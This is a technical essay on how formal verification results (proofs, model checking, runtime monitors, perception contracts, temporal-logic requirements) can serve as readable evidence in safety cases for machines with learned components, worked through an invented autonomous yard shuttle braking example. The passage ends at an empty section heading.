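# Formal verification results as readable evidence in safety cases for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

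## What a safety case is and where formal results enter it

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and acts on the physical world through brakes, motors, valves or control surfaces. Cars, aircraft, warehouse robots and chemical plants are examples. Many now contain a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Before such a machine goes into service, its maker generally has to persuade a certifier that it is safe enough. "Certifier" here means any regulator, independent assessor or auditor outside the project.

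The maker of a system writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Assurance case is the wider term, which also covers arguments about security and other properties. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) ties the justification to "a given application in a defined operating environment", so a vehicle's safety case for a fenced yard does not cover its use on a public road. The places, weather, speeds and traffic for which the maker claims safety are the operating conditions, which the vehicle industry often calls the operational design domain.

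A safety case cannot guarantee safety. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains that "all circumstances it will encounter" and "everything that could go wrong" may both be infinite, while engineers have finite time and money to explore them. Older assurance methods relied on studying accidents and writing down the practices that would have prevented them. DO-178C, the current guidance for software on commercial aircraft, is still partly based on this approach. Rushby finds that it sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for its methods. The safety record of modern airliners suggests that these objectives work, but they are less helpful for a machine unlike its predecessors, where the maker has to supply the reasoning along with the evidence.

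Nobody writes the behaviour of a learned component line by line, as they do for conventional software. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that developers discover what AI systems can do after training, whereas in a classical safety case they start from a precise specification and check whether the product meets it. The paper mainly concerns generative models, whose behaviour varies with prompts and updates. A camera network with frozen weights and a single number as its output is simpler, but it shares the root problem that no document specifies what it should output for each combination of pixel values.

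Formal verification shows, by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, that a model, program or network satisfies a formal requirement, which is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. A proof can cover cases that no test campaign would reach. But it concerns a mathematical object, while the certifier has to decide about a physical machine in its working environment, and much of the work is in connecting the two.

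### A yard shuttle that brakes for obstacles

An invented example makes the connection concrete. All its numbers are illustrative.

A driverless shuttle carries goods around a yard at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h) and approaches a stationary obstacle. A camera network, the learned component, estimates the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 s. The braking filter, which is conventional software, reads each estimate and applies full braking once an estimate is 14.5 m or less. Full braking slows the shuttle at 5 m/s² and continues until standstill, whatever the later estimates are. The claim is that the shuttle stops at least 2 m from the obstacle.

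The threshold is the sum of four distances. Stopping from speed *v* at constant deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, here 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. The filter receives an estimate only once per 0.1 s cycle, in which the shuttle covers 1 m at top speed. The permitted estimation error adds 1.5 m, and the clearance adds 2 m.

10 m + 1 m + 1.5 m + 2 m = 14.5 m

The sum is large enough. The last estimate before braking starts is above 14.5 m and at most 1.5 m too high, so the true distance at that moment is more than 13 m. The shuttle travels at most 1 m before the next estimate triggers the brakes, which leaves more than 12 m. Braking uses up to 10 m, so more than 2 m remains. If the estimate is too low, the shuttle brakes early, from as far out as 16 m, and at top speed stops up to 6 m short, which is inconvenient but does not weaken the claim.

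This reasoning holds only if an earlier estimate exceeded 14.5 m, so the example requires the first estimate to be above that distance. Without this condition, the filter could not prevent a collision with a pallet that comes into view round a corner at 8 m, because stopping takes 10 m even if the filter brakes at once. The calculation also depends on full braking beginning the moment the estimate arrives. If the brakes took a further 0.1 s to respond, stopping would take another metre.

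One real system of this general kind is SMIRK, an automatic emergency-braking system that relies on machine learning to react to pedestrians. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes it in a review of assurance work.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers build a safety case out of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete", an example from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or lower claims to a higher claim. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report, a hazard log or the output of a proof tool. Every branch of the case should end in evidence or an explicit assumption.

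Two graphical notations are widely used. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a safety consultancy. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives its current rules. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly explains how lower goals support a higher one. A circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim of its own. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

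A fragment of the shuttle's safety case needs only four boxes:

- Goal G1: "The shuttle stops at least 2 m short of a stationary obstacle."
- Goal G2: "The distance estimate is never more than 1.5 m too high."
- Goal G3: "If the estimate is never more than 1.5 m too high, the filter and brakes leave at least 2 m."
- Solution Sn1: "Proof report for the braking filter."

G1 is at the top, with G2 and G3 side by side beneath it and Sn1 beneath G3. Lines with solid arrowheads run down from each goal to whatever supports it. Whoever draws those lines claims that G2 and G3 together suffice for G1, and that the proof report suffices for G3. G3 has the form of a contract, which pairs what a component assumes with what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A context box beside G1 would give the operating conditions and the starting condition, and an assumption box beside G3 would record that the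 brakes deliver 5 m/s² immediately. G2, the goal about the learned component, has nothing beneath it, and GSN marks it with a hollow diamond to show that the author has not developed it.

In CAE the same fragment becomes three claims and one item of evidence, with an optional argument node to explain the step up to G1. Rushby considers the notations similar, differing mainly in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows, which in CAE point up towards the claim. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, since CAE users put more into the written justification of each step, while GSN is designed to convey the main line of an argument through its structure.

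Drawing an argument in either notation does not make it true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns in its GSN standard that the notation documents an argument somebody asserts, which the reader still has to judge. Rushby also found that the exact meaning of context and assumption boxes was poorly defined, and that no tool checked whether the person who writes a claim and the person who relies on it understand it the same way. The 2021 standard clarifies the scope of a context or assumption by applying it to the whole argument below it, but the text in the boxes is still ordinary English. The author of a formal result therefore has to attach a precise result to an imprecise sentence.

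### What each method delivers

Five methods supply much of the evidence for a machine like the shuttle, and their results differ in kind.

A model checker takes a model of the system, typically a set of states with transitions between them, and explores every state the model can reach. If a run violates the requirement, the tool returns that run as a counterexample. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the safety controller of an imagined nuclear inspection robot, which slows down when radiation rises and halts when the level becomes critical. In the untimed analysis, the model checker FDR4 covered 209 states and 415 transitions, where testing would have sampled only some of the runs. It confirmed that the controller never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state with no way forward.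 The paper also uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute quantities such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. These figures are only as good as the probabilities entered into the model. For the shuttle, a model checker could show that once the filter starts braking, it never releases the brakes before the shuttle has stopped.

A theorem prover reasons in logical steps, so it can cover ranges of values that no tool could enumerate. The reasoning behind the 14.5 m threshold is a small theorem that holds for every speed up to 10 m/s and every error up to 1.5 m. Someone has to find the steps, which can take a lot of skilled work for a large system, though tools now automate part of the search. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to show that a robot searching for dangerous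 gas never deadlocks. FDR explores the states one by one, while the theorem prover Isabelle derives and proves a single condition for the whole machine, which helps when the number of states becomes unmanageable.

Neural-network verification treats a trained network as a very large but fixed function. The user specifies a set of inputs and a limit on the output. The tool proves that the output stays within the limit for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A common target is local robustness, which means that the output stays within a set limit for all inputs in a defined neighbourhood of a given input. For the shuttle, such a result might be that no slight change of brightness in one particular photograph moves the estimate by more than 0.3 m (an illustrative figure). This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the estimate for the original photograph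 was right, and it doesn't cover photographs outside the neighbourhood.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a requirement or an assumption while the system operates. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) mentions monitoring engine heat and the limits of authorised airspace. It also reports on monitors that flew in drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Monitoring gives a verdict on actual runs, so it covers situations that nobody thought to model, to the extent that the sensors register them. The logs provide a trace, which is a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, decided and did in one run. A monitor on the shuttle can confirm that braking began at the first estimate of 14.5 m or less, but it cannot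 detect that the estimate was 3 m too high unless it has another source for the distance. Monitors are also software and can have faults of their own. Scott and colleagues built a tool that proves a monitor's C code equivalent to its specification, and while doing so they found faults in the existing translation, one of which gave the sign of zero as 1.

Statistical testing runs the component or the whole system on cases from the operating conditions, preferably chosen at random, and counts the failures. It yields a confidence bound, which is a limit on an unknown probability, computed by a method that gives a correct limit in a stated share of repetitions. If the network never over-read by more than 1.5 m in 3,000 independent test approaches (again illustrative), the tester could put the chance of such an over-reading on an approach below 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Unlike local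 robustness, this bound addresses G2 directly. However, it never falls to zero, and it applies only to approaches like those in the sample.

### Why "property verified" is not yet evidence

When a verification tool succeeds, it prints something like "true" or "property verified". That output alone supports no claim about the shuttle. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate two claims that are easily confused. The measured claim states what the evidence is, for example that testing reached a certain level of code coverage with no faults. The useful claim states what the evidence means, in this case that the program has no unreachable code. Someone has to write the argument that leads from the measured claim to the useful one.

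The gas-hunting robot of Yan and colleagues shows how much can go unnoticed in that step. One of its requirements is that the robot shall raise a flag if it detects a dangerous gas. In the formal version, whenever an event named "stop" arrives, an event named "flag" shall follow, and "stop" stands in for the detection of gas. A model checker could return "true" for this property even if the robot's artificial nose missed every leak. Yan and colleagues are open about the substitution and confine their claims to the software, but a reader who sees only the English requirement and the word "true" could not tell that the substitution had been made.

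Their safety cases connect the two in layers: a claim that the software implements the requirement, below it a claim that model checking or theorem proving verified the requirement, and below that the result. Abeywickrama and colleagues generate a similar structure automatically, with a goal for each property, the formula attached as context and the tool's output as the solution. This usefully keeps the argument up to date with the latest results, but no software in the chain can check whether the formula captures what the engineers meant. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), the proof supports the claim that the formal requirement holds. A separate claim, that the formal requirement is a valid rendering of the original one, is marked as an assumption for human reviewers to settle.

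An author can just as easily leave out an assumption about the world. Suppose a theorem prover confirms G3 for camera network errors of up to 1.5 m, but on a wet morning the network over-reads by 3 m. By the same arithmetic as before, the clearance could be as little as 0.5 m. The proof is still correct because it doesn't cover errors that large. An author who cites it without stating the 1.5 m limit is claiming more than was proved.

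The way a tool works also limits what its results show. The verifier that Scott and colleagues built analyses code compiled without optimisation, but users may turn optimisation on for the version they deploy. The proof then applies to the deployed code only if the compiler optimises correctly. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold, such as the tool, the compiler and the model. Scott and colleagues have their verifier display each step of a proof with a plain description beside the formula, and they sketch how to arrange the steps in GSN. They say they have not finished making this acceptable to auditors.

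Most steps in a safety case are inductive, meaning that they give good reasons for a conclusion but leave some doubt. Formal results are worth the effort because they can make a step deductive, so that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Given a sound proof of G3, a certifier who accepts G2 and the stated conditions must also accept G1, and can focus the review on G2 and the conditions.

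For that, the certifier needs an evidence record, not just the tool's last line of output. An evidence record documents one result for the safety case, with its claim, assumptions, versions, method, outcome and limits. The record for G3 would have to state that the proof concerns a model of the filter and the brakes, and name the software version that the model represents. It would give the result in full: at least 2 m remains at standstill for every speed up to 10 m/s, provided that the first estimate exceeds 14.5 m, no estimate is more than 1.5 m too high, and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² immediately. It would also point to the part of the safety case that deals with the network's errors, because the proof does not address them.

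## Deciding what to prove, what to monitor and what to test

The proof of the braking filter relies on assumptions about, for example, the size of the camera's error and the strength of the brakes. Each assumption needs separate evidence, and it makes sense to decide how to get it before using a proof tool. A team that starts with the tools can easily end up with a good proof about the filter but no evidence about the camera.

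### Contracts and how they chain

Engineers usually divide a safety claim with contracts. A contract is a pair *C* = (*A*, *G*), where the assumption *A* and the guarantee *G* are statements that are true or false of a single run. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for building arguments from such pairs, and says that a run satisfies *C* if *A* ⇒ *G* holds for that run.

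G3, the contract for the filter and brakes, is an implication, so it also holds when its assumption is false. A run in which the camera over-reads by 5 m and the shuttle hits a pallet still satisfies G3. Every run could therefore satisfy the contract despite any number of collisions, so a certifier also needs to know how often the assumption held.

For the shuttle, three component contracts are enough (all figures illustrative):

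- **Camera network:** within the operating conditions, no estimate is more than 1.5 m too high.
- **Braking filter:** if an estimate arrives every 0.1 s, the filter commands full braking at the first one of 14.5 m or less and holds the command until standstill.
- **Brakes:** on dry concrete and with maintained pads, a full-braking command produces at least 5 m/s² at once.

To chain contracts, the engineer checks that every assumption is either another component's guarantee or part of the operating conditions, and then proves that the guarantees together imply the system claim. Suppliers can also replace a contract with one that refines it, meaning one that assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, brakes that deliver 6 m/s² on wet or dry concrete can replace the ones above without changing the rest of the argument. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications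 for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) expresses refinement using sets of runs, as *A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁, where contract 2 refines contract 1 and each guarantee includes every run that breaks its assumption.

The chain can also run backwards. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation called the quotient, which takes the system claim and the contracts of the existing parts and returns the contract that the missing part has to meet. The shuttle's 1.5 m was calculated in this way, by subtracting to find how much camera error the 14.5 m threshold allows. Nobody measured it on the camera, so it is still unknown whether the network meets it.

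Vin and colleagues analyse an emergency-braking system for a car that follows another. They prove the contract of the control software in Lean 4, a proof assistant. They assume that the brakes slow the car by a given amount with a probability of at least 99 per cent, which outside testing would have to justify. The perception system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. Since the median of three numbers lies between any two of them, the result is accurate whenever both guarantees apply, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues prove this case and use their simulation runs to test the remaining conditions, then combine the proofs, assumptions and test results by fixed probability rules. With the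 same amount of computation, this gave a stronger result than testing the whole system at once.

The example is simplified. Its simulated camera outputs the true distance plus a little random noise, so the tests did not exercise a neural network. Moving from simulation to the road remains future work.

Many formal arguments are weak at the step from the model to the real machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state as a general rule that a guarantee about a model carries over to the real machine only if the assumptions hold for that machine in its actual surroundings. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Only 8.5 per cent of the labels they assigned to these assumptions were for sensing and perception, compared with 53.8 per cent for modelling, and papers often left conditions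 on perception unstated even where safety depended on them.

### Why perception resists proof

To prove something about the camera network, an engineer first needs a formal requirement. The filter's requirement refers only to numbers that the filter receives. The network's requirement, "report every obstacle", refers to obstacles, and nobody has a formula that takes the values of a million pixels and returns true exactly when they show one. Such a formula would be a perfect obstacle detector, and the maker could install it in place of the network. "Pedestrian" poses the same problem. Both words are also vague in ordinary use. A pallet is clearly an obstacle, but people could disagree about a plastic bag or a loose hose.

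The shuttle's own requirement is still hard to prove, even though distance is a number, because relating the true distance to the pixels takes a model of how the yard produces images, including the effects of low sun, rain and dirt on the lens. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, identify the complexity of image formation and the lack of meaningful specifications for networks as barriers. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, conclude that no one can formally prove that a perception module estimates the real world correctly, since no formal specification defines which images correspond to which true state.

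Local robustness does not establish accuracy, since a robust network can be consistently wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) object in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that what we want is accurate perception.

### Bounding the error with a perception contract

Astorga and colleagues instead work out how wrong the network's estimates can be before the machine becomes unsafe. They first prove that the machine is safe with perfect perception by finding an invariant, a condition that no unsafe state satisfies and that, once true, stays true at every step. They then define a perception contract, which is a relation between true values and estimates. Whenever a pair satisfies the contract, acting on the estimate keeps the invariant true.

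In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) split the definition into two conditions. Let *R* be the set of states that satisfy the invariant, *h*(*x*, *e*) the perception module's estimate in state *x* and environment *e*, and *M*(*x*) the set of estimates the contract permits in state *x*.

- **Conformance:** for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in the stated environments, *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*).
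- **Correctness:** for every *x* in *R*, if the controller acts on any estimate in *M*(*x*), the next state is again in *R*.

Ordinary verification tools can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the physics, but only tests can support conformance, which concerns the network and the world. For the shuttle, *M* contains every estimate up to 1.5 m above the true distance.

A fixed limit like this is the simplest case. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge, so Astorga and colleagues use a program that learns a separate contract for each region of positions and angles, while a solver checks that each candidate preserves the invariant. The program found contracts for all 40 regions for a simulated lane-following vehicle travelling at 2.5 to 3 m/s. The team then tested contracts for the vehicle on new simulated drives. Contracts that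 used the same description of the vehicle's state correctly classified 99.9 per cent of estimates in regions where every training image had been harmless, and 89 per cent in the others.

The learned contracts are hard to read. One that Astorga and colleagues print adds two distances in metres to two angles in radians and compares the sum with 0.163. They consider the contracts interpretable, though too difficult for people to write. A certifier might well prefer a simpler limit that fits into one sentence, even if it wastes some of the permitted error.

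Another drawback is that checking conformance requires ground truth, meaning the true distance from an independent source, which a test track can supply but a working yard usually can't. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem by inverting the contract. They compute which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest. This kept the system safe in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated safety, and lengthened completion times by only 2.8 per cent on average. They attribute the 12 failures to the inverted contract, which they learned from data and which did not always include the true state. The shuttle's threshold already includes a crude version of this idea, since adding the 1.5 m allowance is equivalent to assuming that every obstacle is that much closer than the camera reports.

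The contracts also apply to one image at a time, but perception can fail across a sequence of images. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown and never established where she was heading.

### A verified guard around the learned part

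*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs the machine in normal operation under a runtime monitor. When the monitor detects unsafe behaviour or a broken constraint, a switch hands control to a simpler safe controller that engineers have verified. The safety proof therefore doesn't rely on the learned controller. It has to cover the monitor, the switch and the safe controller, and show that the switch happens while the safe controller can still prevent harm. In the shuttle, full braking is the safe controller and 14.5 m is the switching point.

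Safety margins make such a guard intervene early, and its interventions tend to be abrupt. A more serious limitation is that a guard that gets its distances from the camera will repeat the camera's errors, however thoroughly its code has been verified. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards by whether they need machine learning to perceive the world. A guard that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace can use conventional navigation, and engineers can assure that guard by conventional means. On a public road, conventional sensors support only crude guards such as automatic emergency braking. Such braking helps with forward collisions, which make up only some of the 37 categories into which one study sorts American road accidents.

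Their answer is layered protection, modelled on nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steers it back towards its safe range, and a separate shutdown system, assured to a high standard, stops it if both fail. In a car, a primary system and a separate safety system could both use machine learning, with a conventional emergency backup behind them. The safety claim would rest on the backup. The learned layers would need only modest assurance, enough to support the claim that they trigger the backup rarely enough for people to tolerate it.

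Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the argument leaves a good deal open. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and no feasible amount of testing can confirm independence at such levels. Some scenes are hard for every sensor and every training set, and these scenes do not become noticeably rarer as engineers work through them. Layering also does not establish whether the backup covers enough of the hazards on an open road. This question does not arise for the shuttle because its claim covers only one hazard, a stationary obstacle ahead.

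### Narrower operating conditions

A maker can also narrow the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an autonomous shuttle bus that needs no sophisticated perception because it runs on a dedicated track. They also propose dividing operation into "micro-ODDs", narrow sets of conditions that each have their own backup guard. For example, the guard could use radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras with conventional image processing and speed control on the motorway.

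Perception contracts can help to locate the boundary. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a vision-based aircraft landing system and a drone that flies through gates. Its method establishes the states and surroundings in which each system is safe, and identifies conditions that could make it unsafe, such as a low sun.

Every exclusion limits the operator's use of the machine, and something has to detect when the excluded condition arises. Low sun is easy to detect because a clock and an almanac give the sun's position. For a wet surface or a dirty lens, the shuttle needs another sensor, which has its own errors and must also be covered in the safety case. A micro-ODD detector has the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby go only as far as calling it "conceivable" that the detector's task is simple enough to assure.

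### Dividing the shuttle's claim

The shuttle can use all of these responses. Let *d*ₖ be the true distance to the obstacle when the estimate number *k* arrives, and *c*ₖ the camera's estimate, with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. All numbers are illustrative. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The first estimate is above 14.5 m: *c*₀ > 14.5.
2. No estimate is more than 1.5 m too high: *c*ₖ ≤ *d*ₖ + 1.5.
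3. Estimates arrive every 0.1 s and the speed never exceeds 10 m/s, so *d*ₖ₊₁ ≥ *d*ₖ − 1.
4. From the moment of the command, the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² until standstill.

**Claim.** The shuttle stops more than 2 m from the obstacle.

**Proof.** As long as every estimate so far is above 14.5 m, assumption 2 gives *d*ₖ > 13 at each of them, and assumption 3 keeps the distance above 12 m until the next. A shuttle that continued its approach without braking would eventually come closer than 12 m, so at some point an estimate of 14.5 m or less must arrive. Let *n* be the number of the first such estimate. By assumption 1, *n* is at least 1, so there is an earlier estimate *c*ₙ₋₁ > 14.5. Hence *d*ₙ₋₁ > 13 and *d*ₙ > 12. The filter now commands full braking, and by assumption 4 the shuttle stops within 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. More than 2 m remains. ∎

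A machine-checked version takes more care, because software rounds numbers and works in discrete steps. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for their braking example by hand, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, an AI coding tool wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof against a statement that comes directly from the contract, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

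The written proof also shows which assumptions matter most. If one estimate fails to arrive, the shuttle travels another metre and the guaranteed clearance falls to 1 m. If a wet surface reduces the deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the shuttle needs up to 12.5 m to stop but is guaranteed only 12 m. The brakes therefore need at least as much testing as the camera.

For assumption 2, the maker adds a radar and a monitor. Suppose the radar measures the distance to within 0.5 m, at the same moment as the camera. The monitor commands full braking whenever the camera's estimate exceeds the radar's reading by more than 1 m. Until then, the camera over-reads by at most 1.5 m, the sum of the 1 m threshold and the 0.5 m radar error. The monitor can command braking at the first estimate, when no earlier estimate bounds the distance, so the proof also requires the obstacle to be more than 12 m away at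 that moment. If the monitor does brake then, the shuttle stops within 10 m, leaving more than 2 m. Otherwise the proof goes through as before, with *n* as the first cycle in which either the filter or the monitor commands braking. A threshold of 1.5 m would have allowed errors of up to 2 m. The stricter 1 m threshold can cause needless stops, because the monitor can command braking when the camera over-reads by little more than 0.5 m.

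With the monitor in place, the argument depends on the radar instead of the network, and a radar is easier to specify and test. But the radar may miss a narrow post or a cardboard box, leaving the monitor nothing to compare. For those obstacles the claim still depends on the camera, so the maker has to test how often the camera overestimates the distance by more than 1.5 m. The brakes need tests across the loads, surfaces and states of wear that the operating conditions allow. Assumption 1 and the added 12 m condition depend on site layout. Assumption 1 concerns only the estimate, so the shuttle's logs are enough to check it, but checking the true distance requires a survey or the radar.

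| Claim | Method | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops more than 2 m from the obstacle if assumptions 1 to 4 hold | Proof | The model matches the shuttle's motion and software | A run that meets all four assumptions and ends with 2 m or less |
| The filter commands full braking at the first estimate of 14.5 m or less and holds it | Proof about the filter's code | The installed program behaves like the code that the tool analysed | A trace with such an estimate and no braking, or an early release |
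| Any over-reading above 1.5 m triggers braking | Runtime monitor with radar | The radar detects the obstacle and is accurate to 0.5 m | A larger over-reading, confirmed by an independent measurement, with no alarm |
| On obstacles that the radar misses, the camera rarely over-reads by more than 1.5 m | Statistical testing | The test approaches resemble those in the yard | More such over-readings than the stated bound allows |
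| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² at once | Braking tests | Loads, surfaces and wear match those in service | A weaker or delayed stop within the operating conditions |
| The first estimate of every obstacle is above 14.5 m, and the obstacle is then more than 12 m away | Site survey and log checks | The yard's layout stays as surveyed | An approach whose first estimate is 14.5 m or less, or whose true distance at that moment is 12 m or less |

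## Writing formal requirements that reviewers can check

One claim about the shuttle is that its braking filter commands full braking at the first estimate of 14.5 m or less and holds the command until standstill. To prove this, an engineer has to write it as a formula, and the certifier then has to judge whether the formula means the same as the sentence. Several research groups have tested how well people make such judgements, and people did poorly enough that a team should test its evidence on readers before submitting it.

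### What makes evidence interpretable

Evidence is interpretable for a named kind of reader if that reader can correctly say what the evidence shows, under which assumptions, and what would refute it. For the proof about the shuttle's stopping distance, the reader should be able to say that the shuttle stops more than 2 m from the obstacle if the four assumptions hold, and that a run in which all four hold but the shuttle stops 2 m or less from it would refute the claim. The definition names the reader because a software assessor may understand a record that the yard's safety manager does not. A team can measure interpretability by asking such readers these questions and marking their answers.

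Researchers often use the word "interpretable" loosely. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe requirements written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, as interpretable. The term usually seems to mean that the symbols stand for something recognisable and the formula is not too long. Three of the papers cited social-science research to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone but its authors.

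People can misread a formula even though its meaning is exact, so exactness alone does not make evidence interpretable. Interpretability in this sense also does not require an explanation of what happens inside a neural network. A reader can understand the filter proof completely without knowing how the camera network arrives at its estimates. Tools that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an estimate might help an engineer find out why the camera misjudged a wet pallet, but they do not establish how large the error can be.

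In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns more broadly that safety cases may become detached from the understanding people need to make responsible decisions, partly because AI-generated documents can look coherent without helping anyone understand the system. To address this, he proposes an Understanding Basis, which justifies why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision, and a Personal Understanding Statement, in which each participant sets out their own understanding so that others can challenge it.

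According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), an Understanding Basis should also explain how the case uses idealisations and "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for statements that are not strictly true but help people understand something. In the shuttle's model, for example, the brakes respond instantly. Colleagues can question an Understanding Basis or a personal statement, but people can be sincerely wrong about what they have understood, so a team also needs questions with known answers.

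### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of states. For the shuttle, each state can represent one 0.1 s cycle. A formula in ordinary logic describes a single state, and LTL adds a few operators that refer to later ones.

| Operator | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G *x* | always *x* | *x* holds now and in every later state |
| F *x* | eventually *x* | *x* holds now or in some later state |
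| X *x* | next *x* | *x* holds in the next state |
| *x* U *y* | *x* until *y* | *y* holds now or later, and *x* holds in every state before that |
| *x* W *y* | *x* weak until *y* | As for U, but *y* may never hold, in which case *x* holds for ever |

Let *c* be the latest distance estimate in metres, *b* the statement "the filter commands full braking" and *s* the statement "the shuttle is stationary". The filter's requirement is then

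G(*c* ≤ 14.5 → (*b* W *s*))

The arrow means "if … then", and the implication also holds when its condition is false. The formula requires that whenever the estimate is 14.5 m or less, the filter commands full braking from then on until the shuttle is stationary. Later estimates do not change this, which matches the English sentence.

The formula uses W rather than U because U would also require the shuttle to stop eventually, which the filter cannot ensure on its own. Under U, if the brakes failed, the filter would violate its requirement even though it had commanded braking throughout.

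Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits. F[0,2] *x* means that *x* holds at some moment in the next two seconds, and G[0,2] *x* means that *x* holds throughout those two seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², the shuttle takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so an engineer could write G(*b* → F[0,2] *s*) to require that the shuttle is stationary (*s*) within two seconds of any braking command (*b*). Because STL formulas contain numerical comparisons, a tool can also calculate a trace margin, which is how much a trace satisfies or violates the formula by.

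A controlled language lies between the sentence and the formula. It permits only certain sentence patterns, and software translates each pattern into temporal logic in a fixed way. A well-known tool of this type is NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Its user composes a sentence from fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response. FRET generates the formula and also explains the requirement in words and with a diagram. Using the same order of fields, the filter's requirement might read:

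*Whenever estimate ≤ 14.5, the braking filter shall, until stationary, satisfy full braking.*

The engineer no longer picks the operators, so some slips become less likely. However, the reader has to know exactly what "whenever" and "until" mean in the tool, and the everyday meanings of such words can mislead. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) saw this in *Little Tricky Logic* when they asked people to formalise statements about coloured lights. They used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some respondents reasonably described a change from off to on. The students also used a language in which "after" meant "in the next state". The researchers later renamed it "next_state" because the ordinary meaning of "after" had misled people.

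### A mistranslation and the trace that exposes it

Suppose the engineer leaves out the G and writes

*c* ≤ 14.5 → (*b* W *s*)

Without G, the condition that the estimate is 14.5 m or less applies only to the first state of the run. The shuttle example requires the first estimate to be above 14.5 m, so the condition is false there and the formula is true of every permitted run. A model checker would return "true" even for a filter that never brakes. A reviewer could miss this error because the formula still sounds right when read aloud as "if the estimate is 14.5 m or less, brake until stationary".

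The following trace (with illustrative numbers) shows the difference. The shuttle is moving throughout.

| Time (s) | Estimate (m) | Full braking commanded? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 16.4 | No |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | No |
| 0.2 | 14.4 | No |
| 0.3 | 13.4 | No |

This trace violates the correct formula because the filter should have commanded braking at 0.2 s. It satisfies the faulty formula, which depends only on the starting value of 16.4 m. A reviewer could easily overlook the missing letter in the faulty formula, but anyone who knows what the shuttle is for can see that the trace is unacceptable.

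A team can write down a few acceptable and unacceptable traces before anyone writes the formula. A tool can then check that the formula accepts the acceptable traces and rejects the others, and the team can keep the traces next to the formula in the evidence record. The traces will only catch mistakes that somebody thought to illustrate. For the filter, a second bad trace should show the brakes released while the shuttle is still moving, because an engineer might also write G(*c* ≤ 14.5 → *b*), which lets the filter stop braking as soon as an estimate rises above the threshold.

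### How well people read and write specifications

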